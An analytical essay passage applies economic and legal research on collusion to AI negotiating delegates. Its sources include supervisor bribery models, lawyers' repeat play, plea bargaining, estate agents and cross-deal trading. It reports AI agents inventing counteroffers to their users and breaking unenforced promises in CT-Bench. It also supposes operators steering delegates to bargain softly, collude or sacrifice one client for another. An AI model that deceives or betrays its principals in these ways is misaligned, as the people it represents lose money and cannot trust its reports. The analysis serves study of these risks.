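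In Tirole's 1986 model the recipient gets the full value of a bribe, so k is 1, and the cost of keeping the supervisor honest comes from risk instead. The supervisor in the workshop finds proof of good conditions a quarter of the time. The owner could promise her a $10 bonus for reporting it and cut her basic salary by $2.50, leaving her average pay unchanged. If she cares only about the average, preventing collusion costs the owner nothing.

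Most people dislike uncertain pay and want extra for accepting it. The more the supervisor dislikes risk, the more the owner has to pay her, and the more reason the owner has to shrink the worker's rent. A supervisor who refuses all risk cannot work for a bonus, so the owner has to remove the rent entirely and accept low productivity. Mookherjee explains that even this supervisor may be worth hiring if she costs little, because she will still produce proof of bad conditions when she has it, which the worker also wants the owner to see.

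Bribery can also happen before the supervisor has any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) study a worker who pays the supervisor not to monitor him. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Otherwise the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for one without.

### Impressions instead of proof

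A supervisor may have only an impression of how hard a job was, which nobody else can check. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, show that her reports can still be useful, as long as she knows less about the worker's costs than he does. Because of this, she can't tell how much a favourable report is worth to him. To keep more of the gain for herself, she will sometimes propose a joint lie that earns the two of them less than they could have made together. This inefficiency makes their collusion easier to prevent.

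A better-informed supervisor can therefore be less useful to the principal. If she knew the worker's costs exactly, the two could act as a single person, and her reports would be as worthless as if she knew nothing. She is most useful when she has only partial knowledge of those costs.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also ask whether the principal should deal with the worker directly or let the supervisor hire and pay him. In their model, the two arrangements do equally well once collusion is possible. Dealing directly allows the principal to promise the worker more, but this only improves the worker's bargaining position against the supervisor and makes the lies they tell together more efficient. The result does not hold in general. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues cite a model by Celik, with a different pattern of information, in which dealing directly does strictly better.

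Delegation is not necessarily safe either. In one of Tirole's examples, a contractor samples a subcontractor's work for faulty pieces, reports the number to the principal and pays the subcontractor himself. If the two sign their contract after the principal and contractor have signed theirs, they do best by reporting whatever number pays most and splitting the money. The subcontractor then has no reason to work carefully, and the principal would do better without the inspections. Direct control would not help if the two could still pay each other secretly.

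Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2011), in *Preventing Collusion through Discretion*, propose a way to deter a worker from bribing his supervisor that relies on his private knowledge of his own productivity. By offering a bribe, he may reveal that he is more productive than the supervisor thought. The principal promises to compensate the supervisor for any penalty she suffers if she breaks the side contract and reports what she has learned. The worker foresees this and never offers the bribe, so the principal never has to pay. The scheme works only if the supervisor would learn something new from the offer.

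### Side trades that help the principal

Private agreements between employees can also benefit their employer. Suppose two salespeople each receive a $100 bonus in a good month. With normal effort, each has an even chance of earning the bonus, regardless of whether the other does. If they agree to pool their bonuses, each still averages $50 a month, but the chance of getting nothing falls from a half to a quarter. Because their pay is steadier, they will work for a little less.

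However, each worker now keeps only half of any bonus that extra effort earns. If they cannot see each other working, both may work less hard. If they share an office, they can agree on effort as well as money and hold each other to it, which gives their employer monitoring that it could not do itself.

Economists know these benefits mainly from work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom and by Hideshi Itoh. Felli and Hortala-Vallve leave them out of their model, but explain that collusion can help a principal when the colluding parties have information the principal can use. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* describes another possible benefit. Delegating to a supervisor exposes the principal to kickbacks, but where working relationships depend on trust, the supervisor's promises may be more credible than the principal's, and this can outweigh the harm from kickbacks.

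These benefits depend on the two employees working for the same principal. When two opposing delegates pool their commissions, neither loses anything personally by giving way, as long as the other gains the same amount, so they have good reason to avoid the effort of bargaining. Pooling might still help both principals if it made the delegates frank enough to find a trade like the one over machinery, but it would not help them divide a price.

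### Two principals, two commissions

Tirole's model has no second principal, so applying it to opposed delegates extends the theory. The worker's rent most closely corresponds to whatever the delegates can gain together by moving the deal away from the terms loyal delegates would agree to.

In the earlier used-car example, the seller's limit is $10,000 and the buyer's is $12,000. The buyer's delegate earns 10% of the difference between $12,000 and the price, and the seller's delegate earns 2% of the price. If both delegates bargained loyally, they would agree on $11,500, but they are considering $10,500.

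| | At $11,500 | At $10,500 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's delegate earns | $50 | $150 | +$100 |
| Seller's delegate earns | $230 | $210 | −$20 |
| Buyer saves, after commission | $450 | $1,350 | +$900 |
| Seller receives, after commission | $11,270 | $10,290 | −$980 |

The lower price earns the buyer's delegate an extra $100 and loses the seller's delegate $20, so together they have $80 more to share. The seller loses $1,000 on the price, or $980 after saving $20 in commission. The buyer's delegate can cover the $20 loss and still keep most of its gain. If only 60% of a side payment's value reaches the seller's delegate, the buyer's delegate has to spend about $33 to cover the loss.

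For each dollar off the price, the buyer's delegate gains b and the seller's delegate loses s. The buyer's delegate can get at most kb of that gain to the seller's delegate, so the seller is safe from this bargain if s ≥ kb. With b at 10% and k at 0.6, the seller would have to pay his delegate at least 6% of the price to be safe. If the seller's delegate has the larger commission, the buyer faces the opposite danger, a bargain to raise the price, and she is safe if b ≥ ks.

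Equal shares satisfy both conditions for every possible k. If both delegates earned 10%, a dollar off the price would give the buyer's delegate 10 cents and cost the seller's delegate 10 cents, leaving no gain to share. If side payments lose 40% of their value and the buyer's delegate earns 10%, any share from 6% to about 16.7% for the seller's delegate would also satisfy both conditions.

But the seller may not know what the buyer pays her delegate. In the workshop, one owner sets the supervisor's bonus and decides how much rent the worker can earn, whereas each principal in a negotiation controls only one commission. If the buyer doubled her delegate's share to 20%, the seller would need to raise his delegate's share to 12% to stay safe from collusion.

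A delegate paid a flat fee of $200 for any completed sale gains nothing from a particular price, but it does gain from completing a sale that should not happen. The $9,750 sale to a buyer whose limit was $9,500, which left both principals worse off, would earn the delegates $400 between them. They would hardly need a side contract for this, because each already gains from closing. They might still agree on what to tell their principals, such as a story about a rival buyer.

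A commission on the whole price has a similar flaw. At 2%, the seller's delegate would earn $195 from that bad sale. The principals could instead pay each delegate 10% of the gain over its own principal's limit and charge it 10% of any loss. With the original limits, the two delegates would together earn $200, a tenth of the surplus, at every price. Together they would lose money on any sale where the buyer's limit was below the seller's. However, the seller's delegate would profit from persuading the seller to name a low limit before the talks began.

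### Who would pay for silence

The seller's delegate may also discover something the seller would want to know, such as that the buyer would go to $12,000. If this information would get the seller $800 more, his delegate is in much the same position as the supervisor with proof of good conditions. How much the other side would pay for silence depends on who pays. The buyer's delegate, with its 10% commission, would lose $80 from disclosure, so at k = 0.6 a bonus of $48 would keep the seller's delegate honest. The buyer herself would lose $720 after paying the smaller commission, so the bonus would have to be $432. A payment from her would be a secret commission, for which the law has its own remedies.

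Delegates with opposing aims may still keep each other's secrets. In an example from Laffont and Tirole, a monopoly and local environmentalists both gain from an ill-informed government, although each wants different evidence hidden. The monopoly wants to hide proof that its costs are low, because that proof would end its rent. The environmentalists want to hide proof that its costs are high, because without that proof the government orders less production from a high-cost firm, which means less pollution. Making the environmentalists more powerful raises the firm's profits, as long as the government cannot shut the firm down. Similarly, if two delegates both want a car sale to close, the buyer's delegate might not mention a cheaper car down the road, and the seller's might not mention a second interested buyer.

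### Fitting the model to AI delegates

A side contract has to benefit someone. For an AI delegate, that may be the company that operates it, which collects a commission or a fee for each sale. Whether the model itself can have a stake is a separate question. If one company operates both delegates in the car example, it earns $280 in total at a price of $11,500 and $360 at $10,500. The delegates don't need to pay each other a bribe, so no value is lost in transferring one, and the company could collect the extra $80 by making one of its delegates bargain less hard. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no one has observed it happening.

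The model also depends on what a delegate can hide. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, whereas some of Pan and colleagues' agents told their users about counteroffers that they had never sent. A delegate that can invent offers can do more harm than one that can only omit them. A complete log that the delegate cannot edit would bring its principal closer to proof, but it would not show the rival quotes that the delegate never requested, much as Bac and Kucuksenel's supervisor has no evidence once she stops looking.

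Two AI delegates might also find it easier to know what a side deal is worth to each other. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, the supervisor has to guess at the worker's costs, which makes their collusion less efficient. Delegates that could show each other their instructions and commission terms would have less to guess, though they could lie about both unless each could check what the other showed it.

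### What would enforce the bargain

Most of the theory assumes that the two sides keep their secret agreement. The usual defence of this assumption, which Mookherjee calls "handwaving", is that colleagues deal with each other for a long time and so have reason to keep their word. Repeated dealing does sustain some agreements among lawyers and brokers, but an AI delegate may exist for a single conversation and remember nothing afterwards.

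In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents keep promises and whether contracts help when they don't. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Each of six models from 2025 played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

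In the main version, a player could promise to pay for some of the other's later steps, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. On average, players failed to pay 32% of the time when a promise came due. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some players had run out of the chips they had promised, so not every failure was a betrayal.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreed terms into code, which both players had to approve. The game transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player who could not supply them scored zero. These coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

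Plain-language contracts did worse than coded ones. The players kept the record of their conversation, and a judge model read it at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next step. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 46% of the time with plain-language contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with coded ones. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, but players with a plain-language contract made fewer extra deals to fill the gap. When they refused such a deal, they nearly always cited the contract they already had.

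Another type of contract let players promise each other part of their final score, which is closer to a side payment. Players often agreed to very lopsided terms. Where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, 39% of these contracts had only one player receiving points. So these models could specify a transfer of points between themselves, but they were often poor at getting fair terms for their help.

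The agents in CT-Bench often broke promises that nothing enforced, and they did much better when the game itself carried out the agreement. However, CT-Bench is not an experiment on collusion, because the players had no principals to betray and made their contracts openly. They also played each board as a single game, so they had no future dealings to protect. Wyse and colleagues leave collusion to later work with more than two players.

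Two delegates that wanted to divide the $80 from the car sale would need a similar enforcer that neither principal controlled. A program that released a payment whenever the car sold for less than $11,000 might serve as the enforcer, but it would also leave a written copy of the terms that either principal could find.

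## Lawyers, brokers and courtroom regulars

Human delegates rarely need a program to make them keep an understanding, because they expect to meet again. A woman getting divorced may never see her husband's lawyer after the settlement, but her own lawyer may face that lawyer twice the next month. Each lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the other's goodwill, which can help or hurt their clients depending on what the lawyers use it for.

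### Hiring a lawyer in order to be trusted

In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), Gilson and Mnookin make the best-known argument that clients gain. They imagine two people, Able and Baker, who dispute $100 before a judge. Each has some information that helps their case and some that hurts it. Each can disclose everything or hide the damaging part, and if one hides it, the other must spend $15 to force some of it out.

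| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
| Able hides | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

If both hide, the judge still divides the money evenly, but each has spent $15. If only Baker hides, the judge sees all of Able's weaknesses and only some of Baker's, and awards Able $30, from which Able must subtract the $15. Each does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide and end up with $35 each instead of $50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one loyal but guarded delegates faced over the machinery.

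Able and Baker could sign a promise to disclose everything, but a court would struggle to enforce it. Gilson and Mnookin distinguish observable misconduct, which the injured party knows about, from verifiable misconduct, which she can prove to a judge. Evasive disclosure is often observable but not verifiable. A lawsuit consists of many small exchanges, but this does little to encourage cooperation. Both parties can tell roughly when the last exchange will come, and neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

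Now suppose some lawyers have a reputation for disclosing fully, and clients name their lawyers before the case begins. A client who picks a cooperative lawyer may switch at no cost if the other side has hired a "gladiator", and after that nobody can change. Choosing a cooperative lawyer is then safe. If both clients do so, each gets $50. If the other client hires a gladiator, the first client switches to one too and gets the $35 she would have had anyway.

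Real lawsuits roughly fit these rules. The plaintiff's lawyer has to sign the complaint, so the defendant soon knows who the lawyer is. A client can switch lawyers cheaply early on, when the first lawyer has done little work, but later has to pay a new one to learn the case.

The lawyer's reputation works as a bond. Clients will pay extra for a lawyer whom the other side trusts, and a lawyer who starts hiding documents loses that income. The arrangement holds as long as the lawyer would lose more than any client would pay to keep the documents hidden. In the economic theory, the workshop owner had to make an honest report worth more to the supervisor than a bribe. Here the client is the one who might offer the bribe. Both clients benefit if the lawyer turns it down, so a cooperative lawyer is useful to a client partly because that lawyer would refuse some of the client's instructions.

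This depends on each lawyer reporting the other's misconduct. If the two agree to drag the case out and collect more fees, neither will warn their client. Gilson and Mnookin acknowledge this danger and suggest that a client might hire in-house lawyers to watch the outside ones. The economist Thomas Schelling also pointed out to them that many clients need their own lawyer to tell them what kind of lawyer the other side has hired, and that a cooperative lawyer who reports that the other side has hired a gladiator will lose the job.

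### Law students choose their delegates

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the clients' part of the argument on Harvard law students. Each student picked an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. One agent always cooperated, another, the "gladiator", never did, and a third followed any mixture of moves the student wrote down in advance. Students earned $5 each when both agents were cooperative and $3 each when both were gladiators. When a gladiator met a cooperative agent, the gladiator's student earned $7 and the other student earned $1.

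In the basic game, 7 of 40 students (17.5%) chose the cooperative agent. Another 46 students played with the extra rule that anyone who had chosen a cooperative agent could switch if the other student had not. Of these, 35 (76.1%) chose the cooperative agent. Croson and Mnookin also report that cooperative moves rose from 39.0% to 80.4%.

The second of those percentages can only describe the students' first choices. Nine of the 35 learned that they faced an uncooperative agent, and all nine switched, six to the gladiator and three to a mixture. That left 26 of the 46 (about 57%) with a fully cooperative agent, which is still more than three times the rate in the basic game but lower than the headline figure.

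The experiment tests how clients choose and has little bearing on whether lawyers are loyal. The agents were fixed rules on a sheet of paper, so they could not take a bribe, want a fee or befriend each other. Croson and Mnookin call the conditions demanding because every student knew exactly how each agent would behave.

An AI delegate could come closer to meeting these conditions than a lawyer can, because its operator could publish the rules it follows. The other side would still need proof that the delegate was following those rules and that its principal could not change them halfway through. A delegate's good record is also less informative than a lawyer's if each new principal can give the same model different instructions.

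### Lawyers who have met before

Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, looked for the effect in about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania. They identified the lawyers and firms in each case and found that the same two litigants rarely faced each other more than once, but their lawyers often did. Cases between lawyers who met repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle, even after accounting for some lawyers being faster than others.

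This fits Gilson and Mnookin's argument, since lawyers who trust each other should waste less time on disclosure. But two lawyers who bargain softly because they prefer not to quarrel would also settle quickly, and one client might get a worse deal as a result. The speed of the settlements does not show what each client received.

Familiarity can also make opposing lawyers cooperate less. In 2019 researchers studied lawyers who opposed people they had once worked with. According to a University of Michigan summary (2019), these lawyers worried that their clients would doubt their loyalty and that they would lose their reputation for fighting hard. To look loyal and tough, they cooperated less with the other side, which escalated the conflict and cost their clients money.

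Both effects depend on memory, which an AI delegate may lack but the company operating it may have. If the company's agents negotiate with another company's agents thousands of times a month, it has the same reason as a law firm to keep relations smooth, and it can build that preference into every agent it runs. A delegate might also bargain too hard in response to its principal's suspicion, although the agents in Pan and colleagues' games won more, on average, when they had a user to consult.

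### When both sides pay for a stalemate

Opposing lawyers can leave both clients worse off even when each lawyer is loyal to their own client. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police officers and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. The disputes went to final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a pay rise and the arbitrator must pick one. Either side could hire a lawyer. The table shows how often the employer won across the 814 cases.

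| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer has a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helps a great deal when the other side has none. When both sides have one, the employer wins about as often as when neither has one, but both sides have to pay legal fees.

Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated how much a lawyer changed the pay rise that an arbitrator would consider reasonable, to judge whether hiring one was worth the fee. A union's lawyer raised it by 2.12 percentage points, and an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.48. They estimated that each extra percentage point was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer in the long run, and that legal fees were about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. Hiring a lawyer therefore paid off for any group of more than five to ten employees, whatever the other side did.

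Employers seem to have learned this gradually. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% between 1990 and 1995. The lawyers did help at first. Up to 1983, employers with a lawyer offered about 0.6 percentage points more than those without, which suggests that the lawyers were talking them out of unrealistic offers. The effect disappeared after 1983.

Ashenfelter and colleagues also review figures from a Pittsburgh court that sent civil claims to arbitration. Plaintiffs won 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer, 65% when both did, and 24% when only the defendant did. But a plaintiff's lawyer usually took a third of the award, so when both sides had lawyers, the plaintiff kept only about 43% of the claim.

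None of these cases came from a randomised experiment, and lawyers may have turned down clients with weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in a pay dispute, because a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Gilson and Mnookin, who had read an early version of the study, objected that neither side should need to hire a lawyer first if each can see whether the other has hired one and can respond by doing the same. Ashenfelter and colleagues reply that arbitration often lasts months and includes several hearings, so a side that hires early has an advantage until the other catches up. They had no data on when each side hired, so they could not test this.

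The two accounts may describe different situations. Gilson and Mnookin's clients must have a lawyer and can only choose which kind, whereas the New Jersey towns and unions could have saved money by agreeing not to use lawyers.

AI delegates remove much of the expense of negotiating, since a negotiation by software may cost very little, but principals still compete to have the better delegate. Stanford HAI found that a weaker agent loses money to a stronger one, so each principal has a reason to pay for a better model, even if two better models would reach the same price as two cheaper ones. If principals end up paying more for the same results, that is not a sign that their delegates are colluding.

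### Regulars in the criminal courts

In criminal courts, critics complain that lawyers end cases too soon. Over 90% of convictions in the United States in the 1960s followed a guilty plea, which the defence lawyer and the prosecutor had usually negotiated. Blumberg, in *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967), drew on years of legal practice in a large city's courts to explain why. The prosecutor, the judge, the clerks and the regular defence lawyers keep working together after each defendant leaves, and they need each other's help. Blumberg calls the defence lawyer a "double agent" who serves the court's need for quick guilty pleas while appearing to serve the client.

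The court returned the lawyer's favours. Defence lawyers wanted their fees in advance, because a client in prison is unlikely to pay. According to Blumberg, a judge would postpone a jailed defendant's case at the lawyer's request, knowing that the real purpose was to press the defendant for the money. Judges also let lawyers make passionate speeches that would change nothing, so that clients would feel they had received something for their fee. Afterwards the lawyer and the prosecutor chatted as colleagues.

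These favours come close to a side contract. The lawyer gets help with collecting fees, the court gets its guilty pleas, and the defendant does not know about the exchange. But Blumberg rejects the idea of a conspiracy and describes people adapting to an institution with too many cases. He does not claim scientific rigour, and the article does not compare the sentences that regulars and outsiders obtained for their clients.

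The political scientists James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob gave this arrangement its usual name, the courtroom workgroup, in *Felony Justice* (1977), a study of courts in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit. In their account, the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer share an interest in clearing cases and avoiding surprises, even though their official roles are opposed.

The assumption that heavy caseloads explain how courtroom regulars bargain needs testing, according to *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure*, which cites Albert Alschuler's earlier work as an example of that assumption. If regulars would bargain the same way with fewer cases, hiring more judges would not make defence lawyers more combative.

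### A fee that rewards a quick plea

Alschuler later put more weight on money in *The Defense Attorney's Role in Plea Bargaining* (1975), which drew on interviews with prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges in ten American cities in 1967 and 1968. A lawyer without a great reputation could get rich only by taking many cases at modest fees, which left no time for trials. If a lawyer charges $500 for a case, a guilty plea that takes two hours earns $250 an hour, while a trial that takes forty hours earns $12.50 an hour. Even a lawyer who charges more for a trial may not charge twenty times as much, which is what it would take to match the hourly rate of the plea.

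One lawyer in Austin, Texas, had four secretaries and often met clients for the first time in the courtroom. A man charged with drunk driving paid him $250, went to court and learned that the lawyer would not arrive until the afternoon. The man could not miss work, so he called the office, and a secretary told him to plead guilty. He received the same sentence as nearly everyone else in his position and never spoke to his lawyer. The fee was enough to produce soft bargaining without any offer from the prosecutor, and in this case the lawyer did not bargain at all.

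Some lawyers also deceived their clients about the negotiations by exaggerating the evidence, inventing threats from the judge or lying about the terms they had agreed. A Chicago prosecutor told Alschuler that defence lawyers often argued for probation in open court after accepting a prison sentence in the judge's office. The prosecutor and the judge knew the argument was for show, and nobody objected. Pan and colleagues' AI agents misreported offers in much the same way, but without their counterparts' help.

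The defendants had little chance of discovering any of this, because the bargaining took place in private. Many courts also refused to cancel a guilty plea that rested on a defence lawyer's false assurance. A Los Angeles judge began to insist that defendants attend the private meetings after hearing that one lawyer had come out of such a meeting and asked a client for an extra $500.

Alschuler calls the research a kind of "legal journalism" and accepts that much of it is hearsay. Similar stories from opposing sides and from different cities make the pattern more believable, but they do not establish how common it was, and San Francisco's defence lawyers disagreed about that. One thought nearly all the full-time criminal lawyers there put speed first, while another counted perhaps 20 "quick-buck artists" among 40 or 50 regulars.

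A quick plea can also be the client's best option. Two partners in Oakland claimed that they had handled 5,000 cases in a year, nearly all of them guilty pleas, and that only three clients had gone to state prison. If that is true, many of their clients might have done worse at trial.

An AI delegate doesn't get tired or have other clients waiting, but its operator pays for computing time and may charge a flat fee, which rewards short negotiations as it did in Austin. The operator could respond by limiting the number of messages or training the model to close deals quickly. A principal who receives only a summary knows no more about the negotiation than a defendant waiting outside the judge's office.

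### Settlements between regulars

Much larger sums are at stake when thousands of people sue the same company. In the United States, a procedure called multidistrict litigation brings similar federal lawsuits before one judge, and a few lead lawyers run the case for all the plaintiffs. The same lawyers lead one case after another, often against the same defence lawyers.

Burch (2020) describes 13 publicly available settlements, which covered more than 65,000 federal lawsuits. At least one of the five best-connected repeat lawyers helped lead each proceeding that produced a settlement. Every settlement contained terms that helped the defendant end the litigation, and nearly all contained terms that increased the fees of the lead plaintiffs' lawyers.

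This pattern is what one would expect if the lawyers on the two sides were giving each other what they wanted, but it doesn't prove that the plaintiffs were worse off. A company will pay more for a settlement that ends its legal troubles, and some of that money goes to plaintiffs. The extra fees are meant to cover work that benefits everyone who sued. Only 10 of the 34 proceedings that ended in private group settlements had made their terms public, so the sample is incomplete.

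Burch's chapter *The Rise of Repeat Players* (2019) explains how such a group could keep cooperating without a written agreement. Well-connected lawyers enforce their own norms and financially punish those who violate them, much as a cartel does. A lawyer who objects to a settlement on behalf of one set of clients therefore risks losing income from future cases.

Bradt and Rave reply in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019) that plaintiffs need lawyers who litigate repeatedly, despite these risks. They draw on the legal scholar Marc Galanter's argument that frequent litigants have an advantage over people who litigate once. A company that faces many lawsuits can consider how one ruling will affect its next case, and a person who sues only once can hire a lawyer who does the same. Bradt and Rave conclude that this benefit may be worth the risk that the lawyer's interests will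 diverge from the client's.

The same trade-off could arise with AI delegates. A widely used delegate might know how a particular airline or insurer responds to claims, which no customer could learn alone. But if the delegate's operator depends on that company's cooperation, the delegate may hesitate to press one customer's claim too far. It might also give up one customer's claim to help another's, which is a separate problem.

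### Selling someone else's house

Estate agents provide a cleaner test of what a delegate's incentives cost the client, because they sometimes sell their own homes. Suppose that waiting two more weeks would raise the price of a house by $8,000. If the total commission is 5%, the owner gains $7,600. The agent, who shares the commission with an employer and the buyer's agent, might keep 1.25%, or $100, for two more weeks of viewings. The agent therefore has good reason to recommend accepting the current offer.

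Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared sales of real estate agents' own homes in the Chicago area with sales of other homes in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). After allowing for many differences between the properties, the agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more, or $14,800 on a $400,000 house, and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

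The comparison is useful because real estate agents handle the sale in both cases. Incompetence cannot easily explain the gap, since agents who didn't know how to get a high price wouldn't get one for themselves either. Some of the gap may still reflect things the data missed, such as agents keeping their own homes in better condition or being more patient sellers.

The agent's small share of a higher price is enough to explain the result without a side contract, and the seller can't easily tell a good offer from a hasty one.

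An agent who represents both the buyer and the seller faces a further temptation. Suppose a seller pays 5% commission, and the seller's agent keeps half of it if another firm represents the buyer but all of it if the agent represents the buyer too. An outside buyer offers $404,000 and the agent's own client offers $400,000. The agent would earn $10,100 from the higher offer and $20,000 from the lower one. By steering the seller towards the lower offer, the agent gains $9,900 and the seller loses $3,800 after commission. The agent may also know both clients' limits, so only honesty and legal disclosure requirements stop the agent from arranging a price that suits the agent.

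A company that supplied AI delegates to both buyers and sellers, and charged both for each completed sale, would have the same reason to match its own customers with each other. It could do this just by showing their offers first.

Levitt and Syverson's method can't be applied exactly to an AI delegate, because software owns no house to sell, but an investigator could have the same model sell the same house to the same buyers and change only how its operator earns money. If the model sells sooner and for less when the operator is paid per sale, the difference in price measures what that arrangement costs the client.

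## Trading one client's interest for another's

A delegate with several clients can make a bad deal for one of them to benefit another, without gaining anything itself. Suppose one delegate represents two small suppliers, A and B, each negotiating a contract with the same retailer. If each supplier had its own delegate, each would make a profit of $100,000.

The retailer is short of cash. The delegate lets it pay A six months late, and in return the retailer gives B a larger order. The delay is worth 60 to the retailer and the larger order costs it 50, so it agrees.

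| | Separate delegates | One delegate, linked deals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| B | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Both suppliers | 200 | 220 | +20 |

This is cross-deal trading. It works like logrolling, except that in logrolling the same principal makes the concession and gets the benefit, while here A makes the concession and B gets the benefit. A sees a signed contract with a profit of 70 and cannot know that 100 was available.

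### When A would have no complaint

A might agree to the trade if the delegate explained it first, but would probably want something in return, and B could pay A. Any payment between 30 and 50 leaves neither supplier worse off than with separate delegates, and a payment of 40 gives each of them 110. If the larger order had raised B's profit by only 20, no payment could have satisfied both.

The suppliers could also agree in advance to let the delegate make any trade that raises their combined total. If each is equally likely to gain or lose from a trade, each can expect an average of 110 per deal instead of 100. A supplier that could not survive a year at 70 might still refuse.

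The rule also stops being attractive if the same supplier keeps making the concessions. At these figures, a supplier loses overall if it is in A's position in more than five out of every eight deals. A delegate who tells A that gains and losses even out should therefore be able to show that they have done so for A.

Without consent, compensation or such a rule, the trade betrays A. A hired the delegate to get a good contract for A, and the delegate gave up part of that contract's value to benefit another client. The higher total doesn't justify this, because A never agreed to have its interests pooled with another client's. The delegate may also gain from the trade. If it earns 10% of each supplier's profit, its income rises from 20 to 22.

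### Why more deals make favours easier to keep

The retailer's delegate could accept the late payment and then ignore B's order. If the two delegates deal with each other only once, nothing stops it. If they handle many contracts together, a broken promise in one can end the favours in all the others.

Suppose the delegates have two continuing exchanges of favours. In the first, the retailer's delegate would gain 10 now by breaking a promise but lose 20 in future favours, so it keeps its word. In the second, it would gain 25 and lose 18, so that exchange would collapse on its own. But if cheating in either exchange ends both, a delegate that cheats in both gains 35 and loses 38, so both exchanges survive.

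Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this happens among companies that compete in several markets. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a compact version of their result. Two firms charge the monopoly price and split the profit. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit for one period, and after that competition reduces both firms' profits to zero. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due next period. Keeping the monopoly price is worth 1/(2(1 − δ)) times one period's total profit to each firm, while undercutting is worth 1 times that profit, so the firms can collude if δ ≥ 1/2.

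In a second market the firms meet only every other period. A dollar from the next meeting is worth δ² today, so collusion there needs δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.707. If the two markets' profits are worth the same today and cheating in one ends collusion in both, the two conditions combine into one:

δ + δ² ≥ 1.

A δ of about 0.618 is enough to satisfy it. At δ = 0.65, for example, the second market has 0.4225, which is 0.0775 less than it needs, but the first market's surplus of 0.15 more than covers the shortfall.

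Neubauer (1999) explains that pooling does nothing if the relationships are identical, because none has spare enforcement that could support another. A delegate that would cheat in one exchange would cheat in both, doubling its gain and its loss. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, finds that contact across markets always helps firms collude if each extra dollar of profit matters less to a firm than the one before, because losing every market at once is then especially harmful.

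Linking deals can also make cooperation more fragile when the parties cannot tell cheating from bad luck. Thomas imagines two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If they stop colluding in both markets after a slump in either, the chance that collusion ends in both rises to 7/16. Thomas admits that these strategies are too simple, and finds that better ones sometimes make linking profitable. Delegates would have the same difficulty, since a poor offer could reflect either a broken promise or a real limit set by a principal.

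Airlines provide some evidence from outside the models. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that carriers that share few routes do not cooperate on fares, while those that share many coordinate almost perfectly. The airlines' owners profit from this at the passengers' expense. Two delegates who exchanged favours could rely on the same threat of retaliation, but at the expense of their own clients.

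### A lawyer with many clients and one opponent

Lawyers face this problem whenever they represent many people against the same company. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(g) covers aggregate settlements, in which a lawyer settles several clients' claims together. Every American state has adopted some version of the rule, according to *Aggregate Settlements and Attorney Liability* (Baker, 2016). Each client must give informed consent in writing after the lawyer discloses all the claims involved and each person's part in the settlement. According to *Disaggregating the Aggregate Settlement Rule*, in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter, the rule is meant to stop a lawyer from sacrificing one client to gain an advantage for another. A lawyer in the delegate's position would have to show A both the 70 and the 150.

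Lawyers often disclose this information in a table. In Baker's example, the 100 people with the mildest injuries would receive $10,000 each, 72 would receive $25,000 each, and the 24 worst injured would receive $120,000 each. Someone in the first group can see what the others are getting and ask why. A client whose lawyer breaks the rule may be able to recover the lawyer's fee without proving any financial loss. This would matter to A, who would struggle to prove that a contract worth 100 had been possible.

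The D.C. Bar advises that the rule can apply to separate cases against the same party. It fits less easily when A and B have different opponents who share a lawyer. The two lawyers could exchange favours without making a joint settlement. A general rule on conflicts of interest would still apply if the duties of A and B's lawyer to B were likely to limit the work for A, but A would have to discover the connection first.

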